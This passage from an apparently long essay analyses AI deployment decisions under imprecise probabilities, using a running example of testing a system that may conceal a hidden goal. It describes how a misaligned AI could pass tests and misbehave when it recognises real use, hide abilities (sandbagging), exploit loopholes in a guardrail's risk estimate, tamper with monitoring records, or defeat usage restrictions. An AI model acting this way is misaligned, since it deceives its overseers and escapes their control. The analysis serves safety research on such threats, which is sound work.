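The size of the cap depends on how much the AI dislikes behaving well in real use. In the coding example from Kovařík and colleagues, the assistant lost nothing by complying in real use, so no cap below 1 applied. If a misaligned AI would rather behave well in real use than not be deployed, the overseer can induce it to choose the good action every time. Testing then fails to expose the AI, but the AI does no harm as long as it cannot tell when it is in real use.

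An overseer can even benefit from deploying an AI known to be misaligned. If a good action has a value of *G* to the overseer and a bad one has a value of −1, this is possible when *R* is greater than 1/*G*. The overseer promises to deploy any AI whose share of good actions in the tests reaches a cutoff just below *R*/(*R* + 1). With many tests, a misaligned AI does best by staying just above the cutoff, and it has to behave equally well in real use. This works only if the overseer can commit to it in advance, whereas screening out misaligned AIs does not require commitment.

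Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that remembers everything but does not know how many tests there will be. An overseer who can commit to a random number of tests does as well as one who erases the AI's memory. Without commitment, the tests have no value, because a misaligned AI misbehaves once it knows that no tests remain, and an overseer who foresees this will not deploy the AI at that point unless the prior already justified deployment.

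*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that this kind of testing depends on the AI being unable to distinguish a simulation from the real world. That premise looks weaker than it did in 2024, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. But Chen and colleagues also prove that, even if the AI sees clues about where it is, enough tests will expose nearly every misaligned AI, provided that each possible clue has at least some minimum probability of appearing in any test. A misaligned AI must sometimes misbehave after some clue, since otherwise it would have no reason to want deployment, and with enough tests that clue will appear repeatedly.

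If an AI recognises most tests, this method therefore needs more tests but can still work. If only one test in 25 looks like real use to the AI, about 250 tests give as much evidence as ten that all look like real use. The method fails if the AI can rely on a clue that can appear only in real use, such as news of an event that happened after the tests.

In all these models the overseer knows what the AI can do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), both the AI's preferences and its abilities are unknown. The paper assumes that an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks, so the overseer has to give capable systems a reason not to sandbag but need not worry about weak systems posing as strong ones.

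### Bounding harm by the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions against a set of theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability that a given action will cause harm. Averaging over the theories is dangerous if the correct one is in the minority, so the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if this exceeds a chosen limit.

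To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail starts with a single prior over them, updates it by Bayes' rule and ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α (not Hurwicz's α) of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. At α = 1 only the top theory counts as plausible, and a lower α includes more.

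The guarantee holds because evidence seldom counts strongly against a true theory. If the true theory has a prior probability of *w*, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ*w* is at most δ. So if α is less than δ*w*, the true theory has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never leaving the set. While it remains there, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. For *w* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. The result holds even if the observations are not independent, but nobody knows *w* in advance, so nobody can be sure that α is low enough.

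In the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the theories that survive the cutoff work like a set of priors, and the guardrail uses the upper probability of harm over that set. Unlike Walley or the robust Bayesians, Bengio and colleagues need a precise prior to build the set. Their cutoff resembles rules that discard priors that predict badly, and it has the same problem with staged behaviour.

In the running example, suppose sincerity has a prior of 0.90 and the other 0.10 is divided equally among hidden goals with *q* = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Suppose also that deploying a system with a hidden goal is certain to cause harm. With α = 0.05, sincerity is the only plausible theory after one clean result, so the guardrail puts the probability of harm at 0. After seven clean results, perfect concealment passes the cutoff because it gave those results a higher probability than sincerity did. The guardrail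 then puts the probability of harm at 1, even though the posterior probability of a hidden goal is only about 0.05.

The method is more useful when two theories fit the evidence equally well. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which harm counts whenever it occurs and another in which it counts only when the monitoring system records it. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two theories. With a low enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is itself a harm under the first theory. If the guardrail instead averaged over the two theories, its decision would depend on how the prior divided belief between them.

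A later version of the paper tests the method on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown rewards, ten in this case. The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which ends the run. In 10,000 runs, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so runs seldom ended in an explosion but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and runs often ended in an explosion. At intermediate values of α, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories. With a high α, the guardrail usually underestimated an action's probability of harm when the true probability was one half.

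Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories, and the possibility that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An agent with a hidden goal would have a strong incentive to look for such loopholes.

### Building maxmin into the agent

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, makes the agent itself a maxmin reasoner. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is unrealistic when the environment contains people and other AI systems at least as complex as the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be a partial description of the world, represented by the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The agent uses ordinary probabilities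 where it has grounds for them and assumes the worst case for everything else.

Formally, each member of the agent's set is a pair, made up of a probability distribution μ scaled by a number λ and a constant *b*. It gives a plan with payoff *f* the value

λE_μ[*f*] + *b*,

and the agent judges the plan by the lowest such value in the set. After an observation, the agent restricts μ to the histories that are still possible and adds to *b* the expected payoff from those it has ruled out. It then rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, this is the same as Bayes' rule.

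Keeping track of the payoff from histories that did not happen prevents the dynamic inconsistency that dilation can cause. At *L* = 8.8 in the running example, a maxmin observer abandoned the plan to deploy after a clean result. An infra-Bayesian observer still deploys, because it also counts what the plan would have earned after an alarm, and this offsets the loss from better concealment. This observer would also deploy after an alarm at *L* = 5, as would anyone who keeps to the Γ-minimax plan.

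Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that a maxmin agent can learn in a bandit problem where each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set. Kosoy measures regret against the most the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets, rather than against the best arm, as in ordinary bandit problems. For certain natural families of sets, total regret over *N* rounds grows roughly in proportion to √*N*, so the average regret per round tends to zero. If the best choice is better than the alternatives by a definite margin, total regret grows only logarithmically.

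One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably. The algorithm can learn the average number of trips, and the average waiting time approaches the best that the algorithm could guarantee whatever the split. It is not guaranteed to take advantage of days when the split is favourable.

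### The trap experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In the first test, the agent chose between two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. It always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first had kept paying more. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would have made the same choice. The agent also chose the best policy in versions of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on its forecast of the agent's choice.

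Their main experiment also has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world there is nothing else to learn, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which but not to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. In the table, both kinds of agent always choose the arm that currently looks best to them.

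| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. A regret of 39.6 amounts to choosing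 the worse arm 99 times.

The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because the Bayesian agent that did badly had such an extreme prior. One arm yields 0.4 more reward per round than the other in a safe world, but the reported regrets imply that it yields about 9.6 less in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm this was would therefore avoid it if the probability of a risky world were above about 4%. The agent that did badly started at 1% when the true figure was 99%, and Aryal and colleagues did not test any prior between 1% and 99%.

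## Whether the conclusions are too weak to act on

The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiments gave up a lot of reward when nearly all the worlds were safe. A safety team that reasons with a set of priors could be even worse off, because the set may leave the team with no conclusion to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's argument that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis. Someone whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1 has no basis for choosing between a bet on heads and a bet on tails.

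After one clean result in the running example, the probability of a hidden goal lies between 0.023 and 0.105. The team cannot call the system safe, because a one in ten chance of a hidden goal could be far too high. It also cannot call the system dangerous, because the chance could be as low as one in 44. Repeating the test makes this worse. After 20 clean results, the priors in the set agree on deployment only if *L* is below 3.2, and on withholding only if *L* is above about 300 trillion.

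The team could break the deadlock with the maxmin rule. But when *q* can reach 1, this often leads to the same decision as the worst-case reasoning that sets of priors were meant to improve on. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats an older criticism that maximising the worst-case payoff is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to "pathological decision rules".

### Where the priors agree

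After one clean result, a prior with an average concealment rate of *q* supports deployment if *L* is below 8.55/*q*. Every prior in the set therefore supports deployment when *L* is below 8.55 and withholding when *L* is above 42.75. The choice depends on the prior only when *L* is between those values.

Many decisions fall outside that band. A writing assistant with no access to anything sensitive might have an *L* of 2 or 3, while a system that runs a biological laboratory might have an *L* in the thousands. The team can decide both cases without an exact value for *q* or *L*. For example, knowing only that *L* is between 2 and 8 is enough to deploy.

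How weak the conclusion is therefore depends on the stakes as well as the width of the range. The range from 0.023 to 0.105 is enough to decide at *L* = 5 but not at *L* = 20. Even a much narrower range, from 0.09 to 0.10, would not be enough at *L* = 9.5, because the threshold of 0.095 falls inside it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Williamson that one reason for using sets of probabilities was to represent options that a person cannot compare, so finding such options is not a defect. That is a good defence of the beliefs, but a team facing *L* = 20 still has to choose what to do with the system.

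### Rules for the disputed band

Five rules cover most of what people have proposed for such cases:

- **Interval dominance** rules out an option if its highest expected payoff is below the lowest expected payoff of some other option.
- **Maximality**, Walley's rule, excludes an option if a single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every prior in the set.
- **E-admissibility**, which Isaac Levi championed, keeps only the options that are best under at least one prior in the set.
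- **Maxmin** picks the option with the highest minimum expected payoff.
- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the best option under each prior. The shortfall is the option's regret under that prior, and the rule picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

The first three rules always agree when the only options are deploying and withholding, and withholding has a fixed utility of 0. The table applies all five rules after one clean result.

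| *L* | Expected payoff of deploying | Interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 to 0.86 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| 9 | −0.047 to 0.77 | Either | Withhold | Deploy |
| 20 | −1.20 to 0.52 | Either | Withhold | Withhold |
| 50 | −4.34 to −0.17 | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

At *L* = 9, a maxmin observer withholds the system because deploying it could be worth −0.047. An observer who minimises regret deploys it, because withholding could forgo 0.77 while deploying could lose at most 0.047.

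Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, distinguishes maxmin from the first three rules. Under those rules, shrinking the set of priors can shrink the list of permitted options but never lengthen it, so a short list is a sign of informative evidence. Maxmin usually selects a single option even when the person knows nothing, so a team's report that maxmin selected one option is no sign that the evidence was good.

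Minimax regret also has problems. When there are two options, it gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, here 0.064, so the observer deploys up to *L* = 14.7. The cutoff also depends on how the observer measures regret. This one measures it against the best option under each prior. Savage measured it against the best result in the true state, which lowers the cutoff to *L* = 9.3.

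Options that the observer won't take can also change the answer. Suppose that at *L* = 9 the team could instead investigate by taking the system apart, which subtracts 1 from the payoff and adds 20 if it exposes a hidden goal. The greatest regret is then 1.31 for investigating, 1.14 for deploying and 1.09 for withholding, so the team switches from deploying to withholding.

Minimax regret can also fail to use the evidence. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by Jörg Stoye about applying a trial to a different population, where the true effect may differ from the rescaled trial effect by up to *b*. The minimax-regret rule follows the sign of the trial estimate when *b* is small, but once *b* is large enough, it gives each option a probability of one half whatever the trial found. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* adds that minimising regret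 before seeing the data and minimising it afterwards generally lead to different choices. The running example has this conflict at *L* = 5 if the observer measures regret as Savage did. Before the test, always deploying is the plan with the smallest maximum regret, but after an alarm, withholding the system has a smaller maximum regret than deploying it.

### An option that no prior favours

Maximality and E-admissibility can differ once there are three options. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which the probability of an event lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The options are a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it does not, and a sure 0.4.

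Under every prior, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best and is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because each bet is worth only 0.25 under some prior, so neither beats it under all of them. Maxmin and minimax regret both select it.

A partial release can be in the same position. At *L* = 20, suppose the team could give the system to half its users, which halves both the benefit and the harm and subtracts a fixed 0.1 from the total value. If *p* is the probability of a hidden goal, this is worth 0.4 − 10.5*p*. It beats withholding if *p* is below 0.038 and beats full deployment if *p* is above 0.057, so it is maximal, but no value of *p* makes it the best of the three.

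Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility here. Tossing a coin between full deployment and withholding is worth 0.5 − 10.5*p*, which is 0.1 more than the partial release under every prior. If the team is willing to toss it, the partial release is no longer maximal. More generally, maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options, or when the decision-maker can choose at random and the set of priors is closed and convex.

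A safety team might reasonably refuse to decide deployment by a coin toss. Maximality then permits the partial release, and the team might have other reasons to choose it, such as what it would learn from the first users. But those benefits should be included in the payoffs. If they are worth more than 0.1, the partial release is best under some priors and becomes E-admissible as well.

Interval dominance is more permissive than either rule because it compares the options' ranges of expected payoff instead of comparing the options under each prior. In the persuasion example, restricted use yields 0.5 if the system is sincere and −1 if it has a hidden goal, so its expected payoff after a clean result is between 0.343 and 0.466. A stricter version that yields 0.45 or −0.8 has a range of 0.319 to 0.421. Interval dominance keeps both versions because the ranges overlap, although the stricter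 one is worse under every prior in the set. The rule is still useful for a first pass over a long list of options because it takes less computation.

Levi used E-admissibility only as a first step. He then let other considerations, such as how badly each option could turn out, decide among those that remained. At *L* = 20, this could narrow "deploy or withhold" to withholding, but it would never select an option that no prior favours, unlike maxmin, which chose the sure 0.4.

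### Caution when harm is irreversible

A team that adopts maxmin because a disaster could not be undone counts that fact twice if it has already raised *L* for the same reason. Irreversible harm seems to favor maxmin because a team that deploys a dangerous system may not get a second chance, while a team that wrongly withholds a sincere one can release it later. But if the harm is permanent, *L* should already be larger to reflect that.

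The team may also be able to delay deployment rather than rule it out. The greatest regret of 0.77 for withholding at *L* = 9 applies if the team never deploys the system. Suppose a month's investigation would determine *q*, after which the team could still deploy, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 5%. Waiting then has a greatest regret of 0.039, compared with 0.047 for deploying at once, so an observer who minimises greatest regret would wait, without becoming any more averse to ambiguity.

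The case for maxmin is stronger when the team can bound the losses from withholding the system but not those from deploying it, and when it cannot expect gains elsewhere to make up for a single disaster. Minimax regret makes more sense when withholding also does permanent damage, for example if patients die because they lack a treatment that a sincere system could have found. Then neither option has a safe payoff of 0, and the team has to estimate the harm from both.

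### Elga's two bets

The most influential argument that imprecise probabilities cannot guide action is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Each of his two bets, introduced earlier, wins 15 or loses 10, and one wins when the other loses, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Someone with a single probability for the outcome accepts the first bet if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, so they always accept at least one. Someone whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8 may apparently refuse both, even though they know in advance that both will be offered.

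A safety team could face a similar pair of decisions at *L* = 9. It first decides whether to deploy the system, then whether to pay 0.8 for a ticket that pays 10 if the system has a hidden goal. Doing both yields 0.2 whether or not the system is sincere. But deployment alone has an expected value between −0.047 and 0.77, and the ticket alone between −0.57 and 0.25. A team that applies maximality to each decision separately may turn down both and miss the certain gain.

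Elga argues that no rule for imprecise probabilities avoids the problem acceptably. Permissive rules, such as Walley's and Levi's, allow the person to refuse both bets. Strict rules, such as using the midpoint of the range, forbid this but require exact betting odds. Elga doubts that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability could justify an exact price. The same doubt applies to an observer who uses minimax regret to set a cutoff at *L* = 14.7.

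He then considers three compromises. First, a person's range could narrow when they act, so that refusing the first bet commits them to beliefs on which they accept the second. But then putting on a raincoat would be a reason to expect rain. Second, they could form a plan when they refuse the first bet and stick to it. Third, refusing both bets could be irrational even though each refusal is permissible.

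Elga objects to the last two proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting the second bet has the same consequences for her whether or not she has already refused the first. What she is rationally required to do should therefore be the same in both cases, but under these proposals it differs.

Elga later withdrew part of the argument, accepting in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) that it does not work against a maxmin reasoner who looks ahead. In the deployment example, such a team foresees that it would buy the ticket after deploying, because the two together guarantee 0.2, but would refuse it after withholding, because the ticket alone could lose 0.57. It therefore deploys and buys the ticket. Elga adds that the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, as the free test at *L* = 8.8 showed.

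In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler objects that even Elga's case against E-admissibility is incomplete, because Elga evaluates the first bet without considering what the person will do about the second. Chandler also shows that at least one well-known rule for sets of priors satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga gives no reason to prefer the stronger version. The most permissive rules violate even the weaker version, so the bets may be more useful for choosing among these rules than for rejecting them all.

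Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit but don't require refusing both bets, and note that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared. Levi also accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets.

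A safety team should consider related decisions together. If it applies maximality to the four combinations of deploying or not and buying the ticket or not, it will rule out doing neither, because doing both is better by 0.2 under every prior. Sally's indifference to her own plans is also unusual. Regulators and customers rely on a safety team to do what it has announced, so the team should count the harm of breaking a plan.

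### Options between deploying and withholding

Much of the apparent indecision comes from allowing only two options, full deployment and withholding. When restricted use is added at *L* = 20, all five rules exclude withholding, because restricted use is worth at least 0.343. Full deployment is better than restricted use only if *q* averages below 0.225. The team therefore has to judge only whether *q* is that low, which is much easier than the question it faced before. Both maxmin and minimax regret select restricted use.

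This depends on the restrictions holding. Suppose a system with a hidden goal causes the full loss of 20, instead of 1, when it defeats them. Restricted use is still better than withholding under every prior if such a system would defeat the restrictions less than 17% of the time. The system has a reason to raise that rate, just as it has a reason to raise *q*, so the team needs evidence about what the system can do to show that the rate is below 17%. The designer in Fudenberg and Liang's model similarly limited the damage from a malevolent AI by limiting how many decisions its report could affect.

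Another possibility is to deploy the system for a share of its uses. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains that under ambiguity, minimax regret never puts all its weight on one of two options if it can mix them. Let *D* be the most that deploying could gain over withholding, and *W* the most that withholding could gain over deploying. The best share to deploy is *D*/(*D* + *W*), and the greatest regret is then

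*DW*/(*D* + *W*).

At *L* = 20, *D* is 0.52 and *W* is 1.20, so the rule is to deploy 30%, which lowers the greatest regret from 0.52 to 0.36. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies this reasoning to public policy, where a planner can give different treatments to different parts of a population.

Splitting is less reliable protection against a hidden goal. It assumes that harm is proportional to use, as it roughly is when a drug injures some of the patients who take it. A system that wants to copy itself or sabotage a project may need only one opportunity. If releasing it to 30% of users allowed the full harm, the partial release would be worse than full deployment under every prior, because it would lose most of the benefit without reducing the harm.

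The team could also delay and run another test. Repeating the first test wouldn't help at *L* = 20, because a perfect concealer would pass again. But suppose independent checks support a different test with a concealment rate between 0.2 and 0.4 and the same 5% false alarm rate. Suppose also that the two tests' results are independent given the kind of system and its concealment rates. Every prior then favours deployment after a clean second result for *L* up to 20.3, and withholding after an alarm for *L* above 3.6. At *L* = 20, the second test therefore settles the decision whatever its result.

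Under every prior, following that test is better than deploying at once by at least 0.22 and better than withholding permanently by at least 0.013. Neither figure includes the losses from the test and the delay. The second margin is so small that even a modest loss would make permanent withholding permissible again.

### Which new facts would help most

The bottom of the disputed band is the cutoff for the highest *q* in the set, and the top is the cutoff for the lowest. With a prior probability of a hidden goal of π, the cutoff after one clean result is

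0.95(1 − π)/(π*q*).

| What the team learns | Deploy under every prior if *L* is below | Withhold under every prior if *L* is above | Top of band divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8.55 | 42.75 | 5 |
| *q* is at most 0.6 | 14.25 | 42.75 | 3 |
| *q* is at most 0.4 | 21.4 | 42.75 | 2 |
| *q* is at least 0.6 | 8.55 | 14.25 | 1.7 |
| The prior is 0.05, not 0.10 | 18.05 | 90.25 | 5 |
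| A second clean result on the same test | 8.1 | 203 | 25 |

A lower cap on *q* shrinks the band, but a lower prior only moves it upwards. Halving the prior raises both ends by a factor of about 2.1, so the ratio between them stays at 5 and the distance more than doubles. The lower prior would help a team with an *L* of 15, because every prior would then favour deployment. But a team with an *L* of 60, which would have withheld the system without hesitation, would now be inside the band. If the prior were a range, narrowing it would also shrink the band.

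A floor under *q* narrows the band more than any other fact in the table, because it rules out the poor concealers that make a clean result look like strong evidence. It could never justify deployment, but it would be enough for a team with an *L* of 20 to decide against it. A floor may also be easier to support than a cap, since a team could show that even a mediocre concealer would usually pass a particular test.

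We can use the formula for the greatest regret to estimate how much such facts are worth. At *L* = 20, where that regret is near its maximum, learning *q* exactly would reduce it from 0.36 to zero, and learning only that *q* is at most 0.6 would reduce it to 0.22. At *L* = 9, the greatest regret is only 0.044, so research on concealment would matter much less to that decision.

### The number implicit in a choice

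A critic who prefers a single prior can accept all this and still object that the team has to choose in the end. If the team withholds the system at *L* = 9, it acts as though the probability of a hidden goal were at least 0.10, so the critic would say it might as well state that number and defend it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single prior can guide the choice. It sets out when delegating to an imperfectly aligned AI is rational in expectation, given how uncertain the person is about the AI's values and abilities, so an AI's greater accuracy can make up for some misalignment.

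Each choice does imply a limit on some probability, as the critic says, but one number need not explain all of a team's choices. Using the same range of probabilities, a maxmin team decides about deployment as though the probability of a hidden goal were 0.105, but will pay no more than 0.023 for a ticket on a hidden goal. The choice at *L* = 9 reflects both the team's caution and its opinion of the system, and someone who saw only that choice could not separate the two.

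Stating the range shows how the cases *L* = 5 and *L* = 9 differ. At *L* = 5, the team can say that every prior it considers credible favours deployment, and a colleague who disagrees has to challenge the set of priors. At *L* = 9, the team has to admit that it withholds because it prefers a guaranteed payoff to a possible gain of 0.77. A colleague with the same view of the evidence could reasonably deploy.

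Manski explains why institutions often hide this distinction. He argues that the scientific community and the public reward researchers for "incredible certitude", his phrase for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. A company that wants to release a system has a similar incentive to report a posterior of 0.066 without mentioning that it assumed *q* = 0.6.

A careful Bayesian can avoid that by publishing how the posterior changes with *q*, which is the first use of robust Bayesian analysis. The remaining disagreement is about whether the team must also pick one value to act on. Even a team that picks one can use the set to see what its choice depends on. At *L* = 9, deployment is the better choice unless *q* averages more than 0.95, and at that rate the test would not distinguish sincere systems from the others. Withholding at those stakes therefore makes sense only if the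 team takes seriously the possibility that its test is uninformative or misleading.
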